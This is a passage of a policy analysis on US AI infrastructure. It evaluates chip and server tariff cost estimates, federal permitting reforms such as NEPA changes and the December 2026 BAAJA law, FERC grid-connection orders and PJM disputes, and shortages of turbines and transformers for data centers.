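| Assumption | Added cost | Added cost on a $10 billion project |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA's main estimate | 15.6% | $1.56 billion |
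| 70% of equipment is imported | 13.7% | $1.37 billion |
| 90% of equipment is imported | 17.6% | $1.76 billion |
| Computing equipment is 65.5% of spending | 13.1% | $1.31 billion |
| Suppliers absorb a quarter of the tariff | 11.7% | $1.17 billion |
| The tariff is 10% | 6.2% | $0.62 billion |
| Servers are exempt | 4.7% | $0.47 billion |

The 70 and 90 percent figures are the ends of a World Trade Organization range, and CCIA used the midpoint. The 65.5 percent comes from McKinsey estimates cited by CSIS. CCIA assumes that buyers would pay the whole tariff. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, so it could afford to lower its prices, but it has little reason to while customers want more chips than it can supply. The estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the tariff applies to each component only once. The tariff could also apply to a processor made in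 Arizona and packaged in Asia when it returned inside a server, unless the rules exempted it. An added cost of roughly 12 to 18 percent seems a reasonable estimate for a 25 percent tariff with no exemption.

CCIA's claims about the wider economy are much weaker. It divides planned construction into three groups and assumes how much of each would move abroad, be canceled or slip past 2030:

| Type of builder | Share of construction | Share affected | Contribution to total |
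|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Developers that rely on debt | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 2 points |

Applying the 20 percent total to $2.25 trillion of planned spending gives $450 billion over five years, or $90 billion a year. More than half of that total comes from the 40 percent assumed for developers in debt. CCIA justifies the 40 percent figure by noting that the tariff would consume most of these developers' expected profit, but does not derive it from data on past projects. If the true figure were 20 percent, the total would fall from 20 to 14 percent.

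CCIA then treats each dollar of lost construction as roughly a dollar of lost GDP. That overstates the damage if other projects would use the same workers and equipment. CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centers planned for 2026 faced delays because of supply-chain strain. When transformers or turbines are scarce, one canceled project can free them for another. The estimate also doesn't count the government's tariff revenue as a gain.

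In October CCIA doubled its estimate to about $180 billion a year and 474,000 jobs at risk. The increase came largely from a bigger construction forecast for a later period, 2027 to 2031. The cost per project was still 15.6 percent.

The same update argues that tariffs would be a poor response to the growing trade deficit with Mexico. The number of data processing units imported from Mexico fell 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA concludes that servers have become more expensive, not that the United States is importing more of them. This is only partly convincing, since an AI server today does far more than an ordinary server did in 2019.

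### Other estimates

Few estimates of the tariffs' cost are independent of the technology industry. CSIS calculated that a 100 percent tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.44 trillion to a $2.7 trillion construction program, but CCIA, a technology trade group, helped pay for the study. The figure also looks too high, because it is about what the tariff would add if all the chips were imported, and CSIS assumes that only 60 percent are. Taxing only that share would add closer to $0.9 trillion.

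The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) estimated that a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips would make them about 22.6 percent more expensive than under existing tariffs, and that businesses and consumers would buy about 26 percent less. Purchases would fall by $12.5 billion, or 3.2 percent of the country's stock of information technology equipment. Earlier research suggests that each 1 percent fall in that stock lowers GDP by 0.06 percent, so ITIF estimated a GDP loss of 0.19 percent in the first year.

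ITIF's estimate is best read as a rough indication and isn't directly comparable with CCIA's. ITIF counted only the $48.1 billion of chips imported on their own in 2025, which understates the loss because a much larger value of chips enters inside servers. It also overstated the loss by assuming that the prices of all computing products rise as much as chip prices, although chips are only part of those products' cost.

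### Whether tariffs can build capacity while exempting the largest buyers

The administration defends the tariffs more on security than on cost. The White House says that a break in foreign supply could strain industry and the military, and that tariffs would encourage companies to produce at home. CCIA's model leaves out the value of protection against such a break. If a war cut off Taiwan's factories, the loss could easily exceed the cost of a tariff, so a country might sensibly pay more for chips to have its own supply. But tariffs can secure that supply only if American fabs are built and find customers.

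TSMC's production cost per chip is about 50 percent higher in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to CSIS. As a simplified example, suppose a chip costs $100 to make in Taiwan and $150 in Arizona, and that the tariff applies to the production cost.

| Policy | Cost from Taiwan | Cost from Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is exempt | $100 | $150 |
| 25% tariff, no offset | $125 | $150 |
| 25% tariff, with 1.5 tariff-free imports for each US chip | $125 | $112.50 |

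A 25 percent tariff alone doesn't close the cost gap. An offset like the one in the Taiwan agreement would make Arizona cheaper, because each chip made there also saves $37.50 in tariffs on other chips. But if data centers remain exempt, their suppliers owe no tariff for the offset to reduce, so it gives them no reason to move production. An AI accelerator sells for far more than its processor costs to make, so a tariff on the full price could be a stronger incentive than the example suggests.

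The central weakness of the January tariff is that it exempts the buyers whose demand could support new American fabs. Removing the exemption would create an incentive to build those fabs, but data centers would cost more for years before they opened. CSIS found that a tariff with an offset for any company that has promised to invest would add little to the cost of data centers, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have all made commitments in the United States. For the same reason, it would give these companies little incentive to build more.

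The threat of a tariff may still have some effect. Companies can invest to protect themselves from a tariff even if it never arrives, and the Taiwan agreement suggests that the threat gave the administration some bargaining power. But subsidies and strong demand for AI chips encouraged the same investments, so it is hard to tell how much the threat added. The threat also weakens if the government keeps postponing the second phase.

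CSIS proposes exempting data centers for five years, then phasing in tariffs as American fabs reach set levels of output. Companies would have to report each year where they buy their chips. This schedule seems better suited to the time it takes to build a fab, provided investors believe a later administration will keep it.

If an AI takeoff lasted less than two years, a server tariff imposed beforehand would probably do more harm than good. When costs rise 15.6 percent, a fixed budget buys about 13.5 percent less data center capacity, and fabs started in response to the tariff would not be ready. If a takeoff lasted more than five years, additional American fabs could be worth the earlier cost, especially if a conflict disrupted supplies from Asia. A president could suspend the tariff as soon as a takeoff began, but that would not immediately replace the data centers companies had decided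 not to build.

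## Faster permits for data centers and factories

Faster permits cost the government much less than chip subsidies and, unlike tariffs, don't make equipment more expensive. Between 2024 and 2026, Congress, the president and the Supreme Court all made federal environmental reviews easier to complete or avoid. But federal agencies control only some of the permits that builders need. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the vast majority of data centers are on private land, where developers need permission from state and local authorities.

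### Which permits a large project needs

The exact list depends on the site, but these are typical for a large data center or fab:

| Level of government | Typical approvals | When a project needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Zoning, site plans, building permits | Almost always |
| State | Air permits for generators and factory emissions, water use, wastewater | Usually |
| Federal | Permits to fill wetlands or streams, use of federal land, checks on endangered species | Only at some sites |

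NEPA applies to projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). An agency must write a full environmental impact statement for the projects with the largest effects. NEPA is purely procedural, so an agency that has properly studied a project's environmental damage can still approve it.

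A company that builds a data center on dry private land with its own money may never deal with NEPA. But a company that has to fill a wetland needs a federal permit under the Clean Water Act, which can set off a NEPA review. These permits have become less common. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, describes how a court ruling that narrowed the Clean Water Act has let dozens of data centers avoid them.

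Federal reviews matter more for the things a data center depends on than for the data center itself. Long power lines, interstate gas pipelines and mines often use federal land or need a federal license, so a developer can have every local permit and still be waiting for a power line.

### The July 2025 order

Trump's permitting order, whose text is in the Federal Register, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also covers the equipment they depend on, such as transformers, gas turbines and chips, and the factories that make it. A project qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

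- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

These conditions let officials help almost any project connected with data centers. But the order's list of equipment doesn't include robots or machine tools, which would be scarce at the start of an industrial explosion. A company seeking faster permits for a robot factory would have to argue that data centers depend on its products.

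**Exemptions from review.** Trump gave agencies 10 days to identify existing categorical exclusions that other agencies could use, and told the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, to coordinate new ones. He also told agencies to presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost doesn't require a NEPA review. For example, if a $1 billion transformer factory received a $400 million federal loan, the loan alone would normally not require a review.

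When an agency identifies a qualifying project, the head of the federal permitting council has 30 days to decide whether to post it on a public website with a schedule for its reviews. The council can then move the project into the full fast-track program, called FAST-41. Only two data center projects had entered it by August 2026. A public schedule makes delays easier to see but doesn't give agencies more staff.

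**Shared reviews.** Wildlife officials were to study ten years of common construction work in a single consultation, so each project wouldn't need its own. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed a nationwide permit, which approves a type of work near water in advance.

The order directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land and allowed the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. It also directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find polluted former industrial sites that builders could reuse.

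Efforts to build data centers on federal land had produced little by late August 2026, when the planned data center at Savannah River still lacked a final lease. Local governments generally have less control over federal land, which could help developers avoid zoning disputes. But leasing the land is a federal decision, so a project there may need a NEPA review that it would have avoided on private land.

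### The exemption for chip factories

Subsidized fabs had a particular problem with NEPA, because a CHIPS Act grant could trigger a review even for a fab on private land. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), which Biden signed on October 2, 2024, stops the subsidy from triggering a review if any one of these conditions is met:

- The company started the project by the end of 2024.
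- The subsidy is a loan or loan guarantee.
- Grants cover no more than 10 percent of the project's cost.

Samsung's grant for its Texas fab was 12.8 percent of the planned investment, above the 10 percent limit, but Samsung had started building before the deadline. The law also excludes many expansions next to a company's existing plant from detailed review if they at most double the developed area or supporting infrastructure. This favors companies that already have US fabs over newcomers.

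The Senate passed the law unanimously and the House passed it 257 to 125, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Federally funded US chip fabs to be exempt from NEPA environmental reviews*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. enacts law to exempt select fabs from environmental reviews* reports that supporters argued that fabs already had to follow federal, state and local environmental rules and that NEPA reviews could have delayed them for years.

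Harry Manin of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected that communities would have to rely on environmental terms in the contracts between chipmakers and the government. He said in Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024) that such terms don't always materialize. The government can also renegotiate a contract, as it did in 2025 when it dropped most of the conditions on Intel's grants.

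The exemption only removes the subsidy as a reason for a NEPA review. A fab that needs another federal approval, such as a wetlands permit, can still require one, which matters for large sites.

### The Seven County ruling

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court made NEPA reviews harder to challenge. Federal regulators had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, but a lower court ruled that they should also have studied the effects of related projects, such as oil drilling and refining. The Supreme Court disagreed by 8 votes to 0, according to ELR's case summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

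The justices held that agencies don't have to study separate projects that the one under review might lead to, and that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on what a review covers. They also recognized that a court doesn't always have to cancel an approval while the agency corrects a flawed review, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out.

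The ruling could shorten reviews of pipelines and power lines for AI infrastructure. An agency reviewing a gas pipeline could probably leave out the effects of a separate data center that would use the gas. But lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standards, modified them or announced new ones.

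### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress considered several permitting bills before it passed one. The House voted 221 to 196 for the SPEED Act, which would have limited the federal actions that trigger NEPA, CIO Dive reported. Another proposal, the Protect American AI Act, would have exempted data centers from key environmental laws. *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, describes how opponents stopped the bill.

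In September 2026 four senators from both parties introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which built on the SPEED Act and other bills that the House had passed, according to ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026). The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, and Trump signed it on December 3. These are some of its main changes, as described in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026):

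| Subject | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| If a court finds the review flawed | It could cancel the approval or stop construction | The project can proceed while the agency corrects the review |
| Who can sue | Anyone who claims injury | People who claim direct harm and raised the issue during public comment |
| Nationwide water permits | Last five years | Last ten years |
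| State refusal on water quality grounds | Possible on broad grounds | Requires clear and convincing evidence |

The 150-day limit took effect immediately. The public comment rule applies only to comment periods after the signing, and agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures.

BAAJA would also reduce the number of reviews. According to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026), the bill would narrow the set of federal decisions that trigger NEPA. It would also exclude some gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and infrastructure repairs that cost less than $10 million. Another exclusion would cover replacing the wires on existing power lines, according to R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026). This exclusion could be especially useful in a short AI takeoff, because new wires can carry more power without a new route.

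Deadlines help less if agencies don't have enough staff to meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must also provide the money to rebuild agencies' capacity.

BAAJA's effect on data centers is mostly indirect. It should speed up the power lines they need, but it leaves most zoning and permitting decisions with state and local governments. It also requires large data centers to pay for the infrastructure they need, so that utilities don't pass the cost on to households. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) argues that the bill helps data centers but is not an unqualified gift to them.

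### How much time federal reviews take

The White House puts the average permitting review for an energy project at 4.5 years, according to Joule Post. Resources for the Future, a research institute, studied solar and wind projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. Projects that faced lawsuits took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others.

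The White House's average of 4.5 years (54 months) for the review alone is longer than either group took to reach operation. The two sources must cover different kinds of projects or measure from different starting points. The 15-month gap between the groups may also overstate the effect of lawsuits, because opponents are more likely to sue over projects that are already difficult.

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but the lawsuits delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. Appeals tend to involve the longest disputes, so a typical lawsuit probably causes less delay.

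These figures suggest that BAAJA could save some energy projects a year or more. The 150-day limit prevents late lawsuits but doesn't shorten those filed on time. Letting construction continue during a lawsuit probably saves more time. None of the figures covers data centers or fabs, so they are better evidence about AI's power supply than about those buildings.

### Local opposition

Local opposition has become a larger obstacle for data centers. In the first half of 2026, at least 106 data centers, with about $198 billion in planned investment, were blocked or delayed amid community opposition, according to Data Center Watch, a monitoring project that Liu and colleagues cite. The count includes both canceled and postponed projects, and opposition may not have been the main cause in every case.

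Supply shortages are also holding up almost half of the data centers planned for 2026, according to the Bloomberg count that CCIA cited. The two counts may overlap, and neither separates out federal permits, so they can't show what share of delays each cause accounts for. But they suggest that a developer who isn't waiting for federal permits could easily be late anyway.

Public opinion has quickly turned against data centers. Heatmap's polling found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. A Pew Research Center survey from September found lower opposition, with about three in five people against a new data center in their own community.

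In the November 2026 elections, more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers passed, including at least 17 outright bans. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing development or adding restrictions, such as requirements to use renewable energy. More local votes are due by early 2027. The National Association of Counties is lobbying Congress to preserve counties' power to decide where data centers go, according to its *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*.

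A company blocked by a local ban can still build elsewhere, but moving to another county usually means applying for local permits again and requesting a new grid connection, which could take longer than the original permits.

Some developers are trying to win communities over. Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about its construction projects, and the economist Jacob Hochard expects companies to offer more visible benefits, such as paved roads or a new school. If such offers work, they could speed up data center construction more than another federal exemption would.

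### The dispute over faster permits

Supporters of BAAJA argue that NEPA reviews are burdensome and too vulnerable to lawsuits, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank, does in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Trump presented the law as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). The bill divided groups that often work together. Labor unions and the clean energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill and why it's* (2026).

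A coalition of 185 community, labor and environmental groups warned that the permitting bill would lead to more gas-powered data centers that pollute the air and drain water supplies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). The worry about gas is reasonable. BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimated that completing every gas plant planned at a data center site would raise emissions from US electricity about 10 percent above their 2025 level.

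Clean energy advocates reply that the country can't move away from fossil fuels without faster permits (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026, *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*). New power lines can carry solar and wind power as well as power from gas. But which projects benefit will depend partly on the administration. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted it to lead to more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

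*The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026) argues that NEPA will be virtually impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies in court. Supporters can answer that agencies win most NEPA cases, so courts were holding up many projects whose reviews turned out to be lawful. But agencies still lost 29 percent of the energy cases in the Breakthrough Institute's sample. Under the new law, a company could finish a power plant before the agency corrected its review, and by then it would be too late to choose a better site.

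The 150-day limit is easier to defend. Opponents who learn of the decision promptly still have time to bring a serious legal challenge, and builders find out early whether anyone will sue.

Liu and colleagues report that opponents of data centers don't expect BAAJA to stop them, and that the law could intensify the backlash. Other federal changes may add to it. The day before Trump signed the law, the EPA issued a rule that sharply limits states' oversight of pipelines, mines and other energy projects under the Clean Water Act. If residents feel shut out by Washington, they may press their counties and states for more bans, which could cancel out some of the time saved on federal permits.

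### Micron's New York fab and the critical path

Micron's first New York fab is a useful test of how much a faster federal permit helps. Its grant was within the 10 percent limit in the 2024 law, but the project still needed a federal review because its site had wetlands. Micron could not fill the wetlands until it had permission, so that part of the construction had to wait.

Micron started building in January 2026. The planned opening has slipped from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, reportedly because of shortages of labor and supplies. The table shows how the opening date would change under different assumptions, using the rough estimate that a fab takes half as long to build in Taiwan.

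| Assumption | Opening date |
|---|---|
| Micron's current schedule | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Permit arrives a year earlier, and construction starts a year earlier | Third quarter of 2029 |
| Permit arrives a year earlier, but workers aren't available until January 2026 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| No change to the permit, but construction at Taiwanese speed | Spring of 2028 |

An earlier permit would have helped only if Micron could also have found workers and supplies sooner. Building the fab as fast as fabs are built in Taiwan would save more than two years without any change to the permit. If an AI takeoff began in December 2026 and lasted two years, the fab would open too late even if the permit had come a year earlier. If it were built at Taiwan's pace, it could open about two-thirds of the way through the takeoff.

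## Grid connections and power equipment

A data center with all its permits can still stand idle for lack of electricity, because its owner has to wait for approval to connect to the grid and for the turbines and transformers that produce and deliver the power. Federal policy in 2025 and 2026 dealt mostly with grid approvals. In an AI takeoff, equipment would probably be the tighter limit, because regulators can rewrite a rule in months, while turbine makers need years to expand their factories.

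### How a data center gets electricity

A developer that wants grid power goes through four steps, and any of them can stall:

1. **Application.** The developer asks the local utility for power. The utility then arranges the extra transmission service with the regional grid operator. Some developers file speculative or duplicate requests, so planners can't easily tell which data centers will exist.
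2. **Grid study.** Engineers model whether existing lines and substations can carry the load. Developers and utilities often disagree about how long the study should take and which upgrades it should require.
3. **Upgrades.** The utility builds what the study calls for. This is where shortages of transformers and electricians cause delays, as can environmental permits for new lines.
4. **Connection.** The data center starts drawing power, usually well below its eventual demand. The region still needs enough power plants to supply it.

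New power plants go through their own studies, which can also take years. In November 2026 federal regulators let MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, speed up its review of about 125 gigawatts of proposed plants and storage (Howland, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*, 2026). The nuclear developer Oklo said missing one round of studies would delay a 750-megawatt project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*, 2026). Another developer, RWE, took a solar and battery project through several rounds before discovering large upgrade costs, according to Utility Dive.

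The shortage of power plants is clearest in PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which covers 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM pays plants in advance to be available in a given year. Its auction for 2027/28 secured 6.6 gigawatts less than PJM needed for reliability, as FERC (2026) noted when it approved a fast track for new plants. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers, but later lowered its 2030 forecast by almost one gigawatt.

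A developer can avoid part of this process by generating power on site, but it then needs a fuel supply, usually a gas pipeline, and must buy its own generators.

### The federal push for faster connections

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to speed up grid connections for large loads, meaning very big electricity customers such as AI data centers. FERC is an independent agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Wright can propose rules to it but can't make it adopt them.

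Wright proposed standard grid-connection procedures for customers above 20 megawatts and wanted a decision by April 30, 2026. PJM (2025) warned that a centralized, uniform process would bring its own costs and delays and could undermine the goal of speed. After receiving more than 3,500 pages of comments, FERC decided against a single national rule.

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) voted unanimously to send six regional grid operators separate orders requiring them to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. The regions serve 200 million people and nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand under FERC's rates, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators*.

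The orders covered five subjects, which the law firm Bracewell (2026) summarized in a client note:

- **Studies.** Operators should treat large loads as a separate category, with a clear application process that discourages speculative requests.
- **Costs.** They should identify which upgrades each large customer causes and use contracts that make the customer responsible for the expense.
- **Shared sites.** They need rules for data centers that connect directly to a power plant.
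- **Flexible service.** Customers who can cut their use when the grid is strained should be able to connect sooner.
- **Nearby plants.** Operators should study a power plant and a large customer together if they are close to each other on the grid.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, describes a timely study as one that takes 60 to 90 days. It suggests defining a large load as a new customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, but allows PJM to propose a different definition if it can justify one.

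FERC's model was the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains. Large customers there pay a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if they need a more detailed study. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a data center, so they probably deter only the least serious applicants.

The pool's temporary service could do more, because it lets a data center use whatever transmission capacity is available for up to seven years, provided the operator can interrupt it. In the meantime, the data center's utility must line up enough generation and complete the upgrades. Normally a large data center would have to wait for all the necessary upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Temporary service lets it start work before they are finished, though it still needs them to run without interruption.

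The June orders did not themselves change any rules. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash." The Energy Department still praised the orders. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

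The orders also leave out much of the country. FERC has no authority over the main Texas grid, and it sent no orders to utilities in the Southeast or most of the West. Developers are planning many data centers in Georgia, Arizona and Utah.

### PJM's rejected plan and the November filings

PJM had already been working on its own answer to the shortage. In July 2026 it proposed a registry of large electricity users and a plan to cut their power during shortages, as Aton (2026) reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. New data centers that did not pay for enough new generation could still connect, but they would be the first to lose power.

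On October 9 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). PJM could still change how it tracks very large users (Breslin, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, 2026).

Another of PJM's remedies, an auction for emergency power supplies, had stalled days earlier. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30, but it postponed the auction after FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). FERC did approve a smaller measure that lets PJM fast-track up to ten grid connection requests a year for large power plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves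 PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026).

PJM's independent market monitor had wanted a stricter approach that made large customers wait in a queue until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the monitor's complaint. As of late 2026, PJM had no such queue and no approval to cut off new data centers before other customers.

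The major grid operators filed their answers to the June orders in mid-November. PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who supply their own generation, and clearer costs.

A year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind, but studying a data center jointly with a nearby power plant could avoid some upgrades that each would need alone. FERC normally has 60 days to rule on such filings, so most decisions would come in January 2027. The reforms had therefore not connected any data centers by early December.

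### Who has authority, and who pays

The Energy Department claimed in October 2025 that FERC had jurisdiction over connecting large loads to the transmission system, White & Case notes. FERC claimed a narrower power in its June order:

| FERC regulates | States regulate |
|---|---|
| How grid operators study transmission service for large loads | Where developers can build data centers |
| Which grid upgrades that service requires | Which companies can sell electricity to them |
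| Transmission rates | The terms of those sales, and how customers' bills cover transmission costs |

This division explains why FERC could order PJM to write rules for studying data centers and then reject its rules for cutting off their power. The October decision left cutoffs largely to the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The decision follows FERC's reading of the law but makes an emergency harder to manage. PJM's 13 states share one power system, so a data center that keeps running in Virginia can worsen a shortage in Ohio.

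Costs are in dispute because customers share transmission upgrades. Buckeye, which supplies power to electric cooperatives in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of demand growth in one part of PJM, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across the region. Buckeye worried that customers elsewhere would have to pay for part of that investment.

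The risk is greatest if a data center never uses the power it asked for. In a hypothetical example, a utility spends $400 million on upgrades for a data center that plans to use 1,000 megawatts but uses only 250. If the company pays in proportion to its use, it covers $100 million and other customers cover $300 million. A contract with minimum payments would make the company pay the full $400 million.

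FERC asked PJM to consider contracts of this kind. Consumer advocates from five states replied that the June order still did not settle how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The permitting law that Trump signed in December also requires large data centers to pay for the infrastructure they need, but regulators will still have to decide which upgrades each data center made necessary. Clear rules could speed up construction if they reduce local opposition, although large upfront payments may stop smaller developers from building.

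### Turbines, transformers and switchgear

Better rules for connecting to the grid can't increase the supply of transformers and other power equipment, because that supply is limited by manufacturing. There are few suppliers, the parts are specialized, and factories take years to expand.

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In 2025 new customers commonly faced waits of about five years, and sometimes up to seven. The price of a complete gas plant had also risen. John Ketchum, who runs the power company NextEra, said in March 2025 that a plant would cost $2,400 per kilowatt, compared with $785 for one it built in 2022.

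Turbine makers have been reluctant to expand quickly because many of the orders from a boom around 2000 disappeared a few years later. Their suppliers also limit how fast they can expand. Only a few foundries can cast blades that survive the hottest part of a turbine, and some of those foundries also supply jet engine makers.

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter a building safely. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie published these estimates in August 2025:

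| Equipment | Average wait | Price increase since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers, used in substations | 128 weeks | 77% |
| Generator transformers, used at power plants | 144 weeks | 45% |

Wood Mackenzie expected imports to provide about 80 percent of US large power transformers in 2025 and about half of the smaller distribution transformers. Workers build large transformers mostly by hand, to a different design for each site, so manufacturers can't raise output by speeding up an assembly line. The cores need a special grade of steel that only one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, produces. Tariffs on transformers and their materials raise costs for buyers, who often have no domestic alternative.

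Switchgear controls circuits and disconnects them when something goes wrong. Suppliers include Eaton, Schneider Electric, Siemens and Hitachi Energy. Waits vary with voltage, from about a year for common types to as much as three years for high-voltage circuit breakers.

Manufacturers have responded with new factories. These were some of their plans at the end of 2025:

| Company | Product | Planned expansion |
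|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines | 20 gigawatts a year from 2026, 24 gigawatts by 2028 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Gas turbines | Double production within about two years |
| Siemens Energy | Large transformers | Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2027 |
| Eaton | Transformers for utilities and data centers | Jonesville, South Carolina, in 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy | Large transformers | South Boston, Virginia, in 2028 |

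Most of this capacity would arrive too late for an AI takeoff that began in December 2026 and lasted less than two years, though it would help in a longer one. Private demand drives most of these investments, so it is hard to credit federal policy for them. The federal transformer purchases in Biden's revoked order could have shifted some of the manufacturers' risk to the government.

### Federal measures that add or remove power

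The quickest way to get more power is to keep existing plants running. Since May 2025, the Department of Energy has used emergency orders to stop several old plants from closing, starting with the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and the department can renew it. On the day of FERC's June orders, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was keeping coal plants in Indiana open.

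These orders need no new turbines, so they are among the few federal power measures that would help at the start of a short takeoff. But they only preserve existing capacity, and old plants can be expensive and unreliable. The Campbell plant's owner reported net costs of about $80 million between late May and September 2025.

In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the company hoped to do in 2027. New reactors take much longer to build. In May 2025 Trump ordered nuclear regulators to decide on applications within 18 months and set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Even if the industry meets that goal, those reactors would mostly produce power in the 2030s.

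Other policies reduce the supply. The tax law of July 2025 ended credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after July 4, 2026, and enter service after 2027. Trump also froze federal approvals for wind projects on his first day back in office, and a judge struck down the freeze in December 2025. The administration argues that AI needs power that can run on demand, and a solar farm alone can't supply a data center at night. But solar and battery projects don't depend on the three gas turbine makers, and developers can often build them in a year or two. Discouraging these projects pushes more buyers toward gas turbines, which have the longest wait of any power equipment.

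### How much power the US and China add

China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to figures from the two governments' energy agencies.

| Added in 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | About 315 gigawatts | About 27 gigawatts |
| All types | About 540 gigawatts | About 53 gigawatts |

The totals are not quite comparable. The US figure leaves out small rooftop systems and includes about 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Capacity also measures maximum output, and solar panels average much less. If China's new panels average 15 percent of their capacity over the year, they supply about 47 gigawatts. Even if everything the United States added could run continuously at full capacity, which is impossible, it would supply only slightly more than those panels alone.

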